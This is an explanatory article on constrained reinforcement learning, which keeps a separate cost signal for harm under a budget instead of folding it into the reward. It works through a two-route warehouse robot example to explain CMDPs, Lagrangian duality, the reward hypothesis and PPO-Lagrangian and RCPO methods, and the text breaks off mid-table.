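# Constrained reinforcement learning with separate cost signals for harms

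## Reward, cost and budget

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent to do a task while keeping some measured harm under a limit. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that is higher when the task goes well. A designer who also cares about harm, such as collisions, damaged goods or dangerous advice, can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs, so that the agent still learns from a single number. Constrained reinforcement learning instead records harm as a separate number, the cost, and requires the total cost to stay within a budget that the designer sets. Much of the research concerns simulated robots, though engineers worked out the mathematics for computer networks, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

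### Learning from a reward

For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the agent is the robot's control program, and the environment is the floor, the shelves, the people and the robot's own body. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (where the robot is, how fast it is moving, what is nearby), picks an action (a command to the wheels) and receives a reward, such as 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. The environment then moves to a new state. If the new state depends on the current state, the action and chance, but not on anything earlier, the process is a Markov decision process (MDP). One run of the task from start to finish is an episode.

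The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. It is usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability to each action, so the agent can act differently in the same state. Training changes the network in many small steps.

The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over the whole run, and the name for that total is the return. Many papers discount it, which means that they multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1:

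return = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. Because both the policy and the environment involve chance, one run is not enough to judge a policy. The objective is therefore to maximise the expected return J_r(π), the average return over all the runs that π could produce.

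If the robot delivers a parcel after three hundred steps, the training program still has to work out which of its turns deserve credit. Many current methods use a critic, a second learned function that estimates the remaining return from a given state under the current policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the pairing of a policy with a critic back to a pole-balancing system of 1983 and sets out the usual update. After each step, the program computes the sum of the reward just received and the critic's discounted estimate for the new state, then subtracts the critic's estimate for the old state. It makes the action more likely in future if the result is positive, meaning that the step went better than the critic predicted, and less likely if the result is negative. It also moves the critic's estimate for the old state towards that sum.

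That difference is a noisy estimate of the action's advantage. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from s. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). An action with an advantage of zero is as good as the policy's average action in that state.

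### Adding a cost with its own budget

A cost is a number that the agent receives at each step, in addition to the reward, to record harm. The simplest kind is an indicator, which is 1 on a step when the robot touches something it should avoid and 0 otherwise. The definitions given above for reward also apply to cost. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines its cost value and cost advantage by replacing reward with cost in the standard definitions. So J_c(π) is the expected total cost of a policy, a cost critic estimates future cost, and a positive cost advantage marks an action with a higher expected cost than the policy's average.

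Apart from its sign, a cost is the same kind of signal as a reward. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, writes the whole problem in terms of rewards, with one to maximise and others that must each reach a minimum. A cost differs in how the designer uses it, which is to limit it separately instead of adding it to the other rewards.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is an MDP with one or more costs and a budget for each. The problem is to

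maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, k.

Here k is the number of costs. For each cost c_i, J_ci(π) is its expected total under π, and d_i is its budget, also called the cost limit or threshold. For example, c_1 might record collisions and c_2 damage to parcels. A policy is feasible if it satisfies every inequality, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

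A person has to choose the budget d, because the mathematics does not determine it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a setting that a human selects, so their benchmark environments report a cost at every step but leave the budget open. Interpreting a budget requires knowing the unit of cost and the length of an episode. With an indicator cost, a budget of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, which could be one long scrape along a shelf or 25 separate collisions. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used budgets of 10 and 25 for simulated navigation tasks, but 25 and 400 for tasks that constrain a robot's velocity. They also note that researchers often pick an arbitrary limit without considering how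 much it restricts the agent. If the budget is so tight that even the most careful policy exceeds it on average, the problem has no solution.

The standard budget limits only the average cost over episodes. Suppose a robot has no collisions in nine episodes out of ten and twenty in the tenth. Its expected cost is 2. A second robot that collides exactly twice in every episode has the same expected cost, so both satisfy a budget of 2. If an episode with twenty collisions is unacceptable, a different constraint is needed, and researchers have devised limits on single steps and on rare bad episodes.

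Discounting cost also means that the budget no longer applies to the number of collisions, because later collisions count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 uses up about 0.37 of a unit. Ray and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by adding up undiscounted costs over finite episodes. They also combined every kind of unsafe contact into one indicator cost with one budget. This makes results easier to compare, but it counts a brush against a vase the same as a collision with a moving object.

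### From queues to robots

The framework is older than modern reinforcement learning, and its first uses had little to do with injury. Beutler and Ross (1985) wrote *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* with communication networks and computer systems in mind. Such systems handle so many jobs in a short time that the long-run average is the natural measure of performance. The system earns a reward and incurs a cost at each step, and the operator wants the highest average reward subject to a hard limit on the average cost. They suggest that an operator might, for example, want to limit how often the system crashes.

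The usual reference for the theory is a book from operations research, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It covers problems in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and must minimise one cost while keeping the others within limits. In the basic version, the analyst knows the probabilities of moving from one state to another and can compute the best policy from them. A reinforcement learning agent usually lacks these probabilities, so it has to learn which actions incur costs by taking some of them.

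Ray and colleagues made the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) central to safety work on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. In 2019 they proposed it as the main formalism for safe exploration, meaning trial-and-error learning without unacceptable accidents, and released it together with Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from task performance and that constraints are a natural way to do it, but they did not recommend a particular algorithm. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), acknowledges that researchers in safe exploration had not agreed on a formalism. The CMDP has remained central since then, and Spoor and colleagues begin from essentially the same definition.

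### The two-route example

A simple problem that can be solved by hand shows what the definition implies. Suppose the warehouse robot makes one decision per episode and has a cost budget of 2. A fast route through a busy aisle earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 5. A slow route around the edge earns a reward of 6 at an expected cost of 1.

Write p for the probability that the policy picks the fast route. Then

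J_r = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

J_c = 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

The budget requires 1 + 4p ≤ 2, so p can be at most 0.25. Expected reward rises with p, so the best feasible policy takes the fast route 25 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 2.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the budget of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Fast 25% of the time | 7 | 2 | Yes |
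| Fast 50% of the time | 8 | 3 | No |
| Always fast | 10 | 5 | No |

Without a coin toss, the robot's best option is to take the slow route every time, which earns 6 and uses half the budget. More generally, Beutler and Ross proved that, with one limit and under mild conditions on the system, some best policy is either a single deterministic rule or a biased coin toss between two such rules. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extended the result to K limits on long-run averages, where some best policy randomises in at most K states. With one such limit, a robot in a warehouse with thousands of states would need the coin in at most one of them.

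Some designers will dislike that, on a quarter of its trips, the robot takes a route whose expected cost is two and a half times the budget. The CMDP gives no benefit for reducing expected cost below d, so the optimal policy uses any remaining budget that can increase reward. Ray and colleagues defend this property by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. That seems right for wear on a gearbox, but it is less convincing for knocks to people, where fewer is better all the way down to zero. A designer who thinks so has to express it by choosing a lower d.

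The example also shows what the critics estimate. Under the 25 per cent policy the average reward at the fork is 7, so the fast route has a reward advantage of 10 − 7 = 3 and the slow route one of 6 − 7 = −1. The average cost is 2, so the cost advantages are 5 − 2 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1. Learning from reward alone would push the policy towards the fast route and learning from cost alone would push it towards the slow one, so a training method has to set the relative weight of the two signals.

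### The combined reward, and two questions

The alternative to a budget is a combined reward,

r − w·c,

in which w is the weight on cost. When the designer chooses w before training and never changes it, w is a fixed penalty. The fast route is then worth 10 − 5w and the slow route 6 − w, and the agent maximises the expected value of that single number. No budget appears anywhere. OpenAI illustrates the contrast with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under a combined reward the designer picks the fine and finds out afterwards how often the car crashes. Under a constraint the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

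This leaves two questions about the separate cost. One is whether separating it from the reward changes what the agent does about harm. Ray and colleagues give reasons to expect that it does, but this is not obvious, because a training method must eventually combine reward and cost into a single policy update. If it adds them with a weight, the agent may learn from something very like a combined reward. Researchers therefore need to measure the salience of harm, meaning how strongly harm affects what the agent learns and does. They can look for it in the policy update, the critic or the agent's behaviour.

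An agent can also exceed the budget during training, even if its final policy stays within it. The CMDP defines which policy is best but, as Ray and colleagues point out, it does not by itself provide a way to keep the agent within its limits while it explores, or to score how well it did so. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails about at the start of training, with people working nearby. In the two-route problem, a training run could go through many policies that take the fast route four times in five, at an expected cost of 4.2, and still finish at the 25 per cent mixture. The final policy would be the exact solution of the CMDP, but the robot would have spent much of its training at more than twice the budget.

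## What a budget can express that one combined reward cannot

In the two-route problem, the best feasible policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time. No weight w in a combined reward, r − w·c, reliably produces this policy, and the reason applies to many larger problems. The reason is easier to see if we describe a policy by how often it takes each action instead of by its rule for choosing.

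### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) of a policy is the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. With discounting, early steps count for more:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Any expected total is then a weighted sum of the shares,

J_r(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a)·r(s, a) / (1 − γ),

and the same formula with c in place of r gives J_c(π). Expected reward is a complicated function of the policy, because changing the action in one state changes which states come later. It is a linear function of the occupancy measure, which already includes those knock-on effects.

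Some sets of shares are impossible, since a robot cannot spend half its time in an aisle that it never enters. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, derives the condition that separates the possible from the impossible. The shares must be non-negative and must satisfy one balance equation for each state s:

Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′, a′)·P(s | s′, a′).

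Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s. The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side adds up starts in s and arrivals from other states. These equations, the reward and every budget are all linear, so the CMDP is now a linear programme, which efficient and well-tested algorithms can solve. Dividing the solution's ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in that state. The policy depends only on the current state, so remembering the past does not improve expected reward or cost.

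In the two-route problem, let x be the share of fast trips and y the share of slow ones. The linear programme maximises 10x + 6y subject to 5x + y ≤ 2, x + y = 1 and x, y ≥ 0. Without the budget, the possible pairs (x, y) form a line segment from "always fast" to "always slow", and a linear reward is always highest at an end. The budget cuts the segment at (0.25, 0.75), which becomes a new end. In larger problems the segment becomes a many-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners, and a budget that cuts through it creates new corners that are mixtures of those policies.

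A designer may want to avoid random choices, for instance because they make a vehicle's behaviour hard to explain. Ruling them out makes the problem much harder. Szepesvári shows that checking whether any deterministic policy meets all the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The best policy can also depend on where episodes begin. In his two-state example, some episodes start in a state that helps meet the constraint, so the agent can do less to meet it in the other episodes. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

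### The Lagrangian and the duality gap

The usual way to connect a budget with a weight is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

If the multiplier λ is fixed, λ·d is a constant, so maximising L over policies is the same as training on the combined reward r − λ·c. The dual function D(λ) is the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ.

D(λ) is never lower than the best reward available within the budget. A feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ d, so the Lagrangian subtracts zero or a negative number from its reward. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound, and the lowest value of D gives the tightest one. The difference between that value and the best feasible reward is the duality gap.

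For the two routes, with p again the probability of the fast route,

L = 6 + 4p − λ·(4p − 1) = 6 + λ + 4p·(1 − λ).

When λ is below 1, the maximum is at p = 1 and D(λ) = 10 − 3λ. When λ is above 1, it is at p = 0 and D(λ) = 6 + λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where D is lowest and equals 7. The best feasible reward is also 7, so the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds generally if all rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and duality gaps are common in problems without concavity.

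The proof uses occupancy measures. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets gives the occupancy measure of another policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of the original two. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and a standard theorem gives a zero duality gap.

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can come within ε of any policy, the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The bridge on the shorter route was unsafe, and the agent had to avoid it with 99 per cent probability. When the program found the exact best policy for each multiplier, the duality gap practically vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when the program took one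 learning step at a time, and it grew when the policy had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike. Paternain and colleagues also concede that many networks used in practice cannot approximate every policy, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

The theorem also assumes that the environment's transition probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range. The gap can then be positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

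### Why the right weight is not enough

If the duality gap is zero, the right multiplier gives the right value (7 in the example), but training with that multiplier may still produce the wrong policy.

| Weight w | Worth of fast route | Worth of slow route | Best policies | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | Always fast | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Every mixture | 1 to 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Always slow | 1 |

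The routes earn the same combined reward only when the weight is exactly 1. At that weight the 25 per cent mixture is optimal, but so is always taking the fast route, which exceeds the budget.

In Szepesvári's general argument, a combined reward turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. If every deterministic policy in the CMDP either exceeds a budget or earns less than the best mixture, then even at the ideal weight, at least one policy that maximises the combined reward fails in one of these ways. He compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt.

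The critical weight also does not depend on the budget. In the two-route problem, it is 1 whether the budget is 2 or 4, although the best share of fast trips rises from 25 to 75 per cent. The weight is the ratio of the faster route's extra reward to its extra cost, which are four units each. A linear weighting cannot fix a particular mix of the two routes, as a budget can.

A penalty on the amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget would work, because J_r − w·max(0, J_c − d) has its only maximum at p = 0.25 for any w above 1. But this penalty depends on the expected cost of the whole policy, which cannot be determined from a single step, so a designer cannot supply it as an ordinary reward for each state and action.

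### With one cost, a heavy weight meets the budget

The failure is milder when there is only one cost. If some policy stays strictly below the budget, every sufficiently large weight on the cost produces a policy within the budget, provided training finds the maximum of the combined reward. This follows from the shape of the dual function.

For a fixed policy π, L is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_c(π). The slope is positive if the policy is under budget and negative if it is over. At each λ, D(λ) is the value of the highest of these lines, so D is convex.

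Suppose some policy π° has a cost below the budget by a margin δ > 0. Its line rises with slope δ, and D is never below it, so D eventually rises too and has its lowest point at some finite λ*. D is convex, so it cannot slope downwards to the right of λ*. The line of any policy that is best at such a λ touches D there, so its slope, d − J_c(π), cannot be negative either, and the policy is within budget.

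The same reasoning gives a rough figure for how heavy the weight must be. At λ*, D is at least J_r(π°) + λ*·δ and at most D(0), the best reward with no constraint at all. So

λ* ≤ (D(0) − J_r(π°)) / δ.

In the example, always taking the slow route earns 6 and leaves a margin of 1 under the budget, while the best unconstrained policy earns 10. Any weight above (10 − 6) / 1 = 4 is therefore certain to be large enough, although the true threshold is 1.

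This reduces the reward. With a budget of 2, a heavy weight yields 6, while the CMDP allows 7. With a budget of 4.9, the best mixture takes the fast route 97.5 per cent of the time and earns 9.9, but a heavy weight still yields 6. The loss may well be smaller in a large problem, where many deterministic policies lie between the most careful and the most reckless, and where the single state that needs a random choice may matter little. But this isn't guaranteed. Szepesvári notes that restricting the agent to deterministic policies can reduce the reward by as much as the difference between the best and the worst policy.

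### With several requirements, every weighting can fail

With two or more costs, even feasibility is no longer guaranteed. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show this with a monitoring problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves between a base, R0, and two regions, R1 and R2. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise be at the base as much as possible. In budget terms, time away from R1 is one cost and time away from R2 is another, each with a budget of two thirds of the time.

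The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step. By symmetry, the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places. It cannot do better because the two requirements already take up two thirds of the time.

A combined reward is 1 for each step at the base, λ1 for each step in R1, and λ2 for each step in R2. The outcome depends on how λ1 and λ2 compare with 1 and with each other.

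| Weights | What the best policies do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base after every visit | Half the time remains for R1 and R2, which need two thirds |
| One is at least 1 and exceeds the other | Spend no lasting share of time in the region with the lower weight | One requirement gets nothing |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything, since every step pays the same | The solution ties with every other policy |
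| Equal and above 1 | Settle in one region for good | Every run neglects the other region |

The last row, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not discuss, needs a qualification. If the agent flips a fair coin at the start to choose which region to stay in permanently, it spends half its time in each region on average over many runs, which meets both requirements in expectation. But no single run meets both, the agent spends almost no time at the base, and always choosing R1 earns just as much combined reward.

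Slater's condition holds here, since an agent that lingers in both regions and passes only briefly through the base exceeds both minimums. The duality gap is also zero. But the convexity argument for one cost does not extend to several. With several costs, it shows only that a weighted sum of the margins, d_i − J_ci(π), cannot be negative once all the weights are above their ideal values. A large margin on one budget can therefore offset an excess on another, as when the agent stays in R1 the whole time.

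### Making the multiplier an input to the policy

To remedy this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose letting the multipliers λ keep changing after training and including them in the policy's input. The input becomes the pair (s, λ), where s is the state and λ holds the current multipliers.

During training, the program samples many values of λ and trains the policy to maximise the combined reward for each one. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a larger state. During use, the multipliers start at zero. After every block of steps, the program raises the multiplier for each requirement the agent fell short on and lowers the others, though never below zero. Methods that adjust multipliers during training use much the same rule.

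The rule also works for the two routes. Suppose that each trip costs exactly its expected amount and that the program adds 0.4·(cost − 2) to λ after each trip. With λ at 0.8, the agent takes the fast route, which costs 5, and λ rises to 2.0. It then takes the slow route, which costs 1, until λ falls below 1 again. This takes three trips (1.6, 1.2, 0.8), and then the cycle repeats. One trip in four is fast, so the average cost is 2. The agent produces the ideal mixture without choosing at random, because λ reflects how far past costs have exceeded the budget.

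Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that rewards are bounded, that Slater's condition holds, and that each block of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's averages. Under these assumptions, the long-run averages along a single run meet every requirement with probability one. The expected long-run reward falls short of the optimum by at most η·B²/2, where η is the step size of the multiplier update and B bounds how far any one step can be from its requirement.

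In a larger test, they trained an agent to monitor four regions of a square for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time. The agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

The method does not find a single policy that solves the CMDP. In the three-state problem, the agent's behaviour in R1 switches between always staying and always leaving, and neither is acceptable by itself. Stopping the updates at any moment could therefore leave the agent with a bad policy. The designer must also keep measuring the costs after deployment. The guarantee concerns long-run averages, so it allows the agent to stay over budget for long stretches if it makes up for them later. The designer could instead average all the policies that the method visits, but would then have to store a long sequence of neural networks.

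### When a finite penalty is enough

A single reward can be enough if the designer wants the harm never to happen. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study systems with a set of failure states, such as a robot lying broken on the floor, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the system enters one. They prove that if the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure and earns the most reward possible without failing.

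The theorem has conditions. The system must be deterministic and the reward bounded. Every episode must start in a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Once failure has become unavoidable, it must also arrive within some maximum time T. For systems that move in discrete steps, the threshold is

p* = [ R_U·(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

R_U is the highest reward per step in states where failure has become unavoidable. R_out is the highest reward on any step that does not lead to a safe state, R_in is the lowest reward on any step that does, and V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any safe state. The bracket bounds what the agent could gain by entering a state where failure is unavoidable. Dividing by γ^T compensates for the delay before the penalty. With γ = 0.9 and failure 50 steps after it becomes unavoidable, that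 division alone multiplies the threshold by about 194. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure.

The required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. In a simulated satellite problem, any positive penalty was enough when the agent was rewarded only for reaching a stable orbit. When it was instead rewarded for being near the right altitude at any speed, it could still collect reward after failure had become unavoidable, and the penalty had to be 111 times the reward for a step.

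A zero budget is a special case because it must hold on every run, not just on average. It removes some states from the problem and leaves an ordinary MDP with a deterministic solution. Suppose the warehouse had a budget of 0 and a third route with a reward of 4 and no collisions. That route beats the slow one when 4 > 6 − w and the fast one when 4 > 10 − 5w, so any weight above 2, however large, gives the correct policy.

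Massiani and colleagues show that the result does not extend to positive budgets, using an example much like the two-route problem. They also expect penalties to reduce performance when random disturbances make some risk of failure unavoidable, as is normal for a robot working near people. They leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for policies represented by neural networks.

### The reward hypothesis

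Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Szepesvári presented constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) as a challenge to this hypothesis.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives probabilities to possible histories of what the agent observes and does. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

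- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition is that adding the same first step to two possible futures must scale the strength of preference between them by a discount factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if a reward for each step and a discount that may vary from step to step can represent them.

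Bowling and colleagues point out that a constraint can break independence and continuity, and the two-route problem breaks both. A designer who prefers anything within the budget of 2 to anything above it, and more reward to less within the budget, prefers always slow to always fast, which exceeds the budget. Mixing one part of each policy with three parts slow trips reverses that preference, which independence forbids. The first mixture is still always slow and earns 6, while the second takes the fast route a quarter of the time, stays within the budget and earns 7.

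The budget also breaks continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst policies to be exactly as good as the one ranked between them. Here the 25 per cent mixture is best, always slow is next and always fast is worst. Adding any share of always fast to the 25 per cent mixture exceeds the budget and makes it worse than always slow, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as always slow.

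One could take this as a fault in the hypothesis or in budgets. The reversal happens because slow trips lower the average enough to allow a fast one. That preference is sensible for a designer bound by a legal limit on average emissions. It is harder to defend for injuries, since a collision does the same damage however careful the robot was on its other trips. A combined reward at least applies the same penalty to each collision.

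Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, which requires the single reward to rank all policies in the same order as the original goal. They require this because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They prove that a goal combining several rewards passes only if it is a linear weighting of them. A constraint fails except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already satisfies it or when the two signals rank all policies alike. A weaker test requires only that a chosen deterministic policy come out best. Some reward always passes that test, but the designer has to know the policy in advance to write it.

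In the two-route example, the constraint ranks policies higher as p rises from 0 to 0.25, and ranks every policy above 0.25 below p = 0. The expected value of any single reward is linear in p, so it ranks policies in increasing order of p, in decreasing order, or as all equal. With a weight just below 1, an agent that moves from 25 to 30 per cent fast trips raises its combined reward while going over budget. With a weight just above 1, an agent that moves from no fast trips to 25 per cent lowers its combined reward, although it has reached the best feasible policy.

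## Lagrangian methods: a penalty that adjusts itself

A designer who sets a cost budget usually does not know which weight on cost will meet it, so Lagrangian methods search for that weight, the multiplier λ, during training. The program starts with a small λ, measures the agent's cost, and raises λ if the cost is over budget or lowers it if the cost is under. Meanwhile the agent learns from r − λ·c, the same formula used with a fixed penalty.

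### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

The best-known version is PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues created by adding a multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They did the same with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits the size of each step in a different way, to get TRPO-Lagrangian. One round of PPO-Lagrangian goes as follows.

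1. The program runs the current policy and records the reward and cost of every step. For the simpler robots in Ray and colleagues' experiments, a round was 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The average total cost of these episodes is the estimate of J_c.
2. One critic estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. From these the program computes a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c for each step.
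3. The program combines the two into (A_r − λ·A_c)/(1 + λ). It makes actions with a positive result more likely and actions with a negative result less likely. PPO goes over the same data several times, but stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent.
4. The program sets λ to max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d)), where η is the step size. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would reward harm.

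Some software carries out step 4 before step 3, so that the policy update already uses the new multiplier.

Under the 25 per cent mixture in the two-route problem, the fast route's reward and cost advantages are both 3. With λ = 0.5, its combined advantage is (3 − 1.5)/1.5 = 1, so the update makes the fast route more likely. With λ = 2, its combined advantage is (3 − 6)/3 = −1, so the update makes it less likely. With λ = 1, the combined advantage is zero for both routes, so the update leaves the policy unchanged.

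Dividing by 1 + λ limits the size of the update. It only rescales the objective, so it does not change which policy is best for a given λ. With a multiplier of 9, the fast route would have a combined advantage of 3 − 27 = −24 without the division, compared with −2.4 with it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, warn that such large steps destabilise learning. After the division, reward and cost have weights of 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. At λ = 9, reward has only 10 per cent of the weight, so a high multiplier also slows learning of the task.

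Separate critics allow λ to change quickly. A single critic trained on r − λ·c would have to relearn its estimates whenever λ changed, whereas expected future reward and cost depend only on the policy. Using a separate cost critic doesn't by itself give harm extra weight, because if every critic were exact, a single critic's estimate would equal V_r − λ·V_c and lead to the same update.

Ray and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on 18 simulated robot tasks with a budget of 25. By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's average excess over the budget was 2.6 per cent of unconstrained PPO's, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 1.8 per cent. But they earned only 24 and 33 per cent of unconstrained PPO's return, respectively.

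The designer no longer has to choose the weight, but must choose its starting value and how fast it changes. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of a software library's manual, warns that large values can leave the agent with little reward, small ones can leave it over budget, and different tasks need different settings. The choice of optimiser also matters. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, from another library's manual, gives a budget of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. If the first episodes have an average cost of 50, the rule in step 4 would raise λ to 0.876 in one update. But SafePO applies the update through Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the first step is about 0.035 whether the excess is 25 or 2. With Adam, λ depends more on how long the agent has been over budget than on how far over it is.

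### Why the multiplier should move more slowly than the policy

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) proposed an early version for deep reinforcement learning, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO). It trains a single critic and a policy on r − λ·c and updates λ with the rule in step 4. Their convergence proof requires that the critic learn fastest and λ slowest, and that the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's shrink to zero during training.

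The measured cost is a useful guide to λ only if the policy has adapted to the current λ. The dual function D(λ) has slope d − J_c(π) when π is the best policy for that λ, so step 4 moves λ towards the lowest point of D. If λ changes before the policy has adapted, the program measures the cost of a policy still adapted to an earlier, lower λ, and raises λ again for harm that the agent was already learning to avoid.

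Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability one to a policy within the budget if λ changes slowly enough. They assume that returns are bounded and that every local minimum of the discounted cost is within the budget, so an agent that keeps reducing cost cannot get stuck above it. The theorem does not guarantee that the final policy is the best one within the budget. If the second assumption fails, the final policy may be over budget, and the cost term then only discourages harm.

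The discounted cost appears in the theorem because RCPO uses two measures of harm. The critic learns from discounted cost, which is easy to estimate step by step, while the multiplier responds to the constraint the designer wants to enforce, which can be an average or the probability of an accident. In one test, a simulated Mars rover had to keep its chance of hitting a rock below 1 per cent.

Tessler and colleagues also compared RCPO with fixed penalties on six simulated robots, which had to keep their average motor torque below 25 per cent. Each cell gives the torque and then the reward.

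| Robot | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26.0%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

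No fixed penalty weight suited every robot. A weight of 0.1 was too light for the swimmer but so heavy for the half-cheetah that the robot earned no reward. RCPO stayed below the limit or close to it every time, going slightly over for three robots. The humanoid used more torque with a weight of 100 than with no penalty (28.6 per cent). In theory a heavy enough weight keeps torque within the limit, so training probably stopped well short of the best policy for that weight.

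The comparison is less favourable to RCPO than it looks, because the fixed weights were so far apart. The ones above zero were 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, each at least a thousand times the one before. A designer who tried a few values between 0.1 and 100, or just below 0.1, might have done much better. Spoor and colleagues have since compared fixed and adaptive multipliers more directly.

### The two-route cycle

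In the two-route problem, suppose the budget is 2, λ starts at 0.05, η is 0.1, and the policy adapts fully in every round. The robot then always takes the fast route when λ is below 1 and always the slow route when λ is above 1.

| Round | λ at the start | Route | Cost | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
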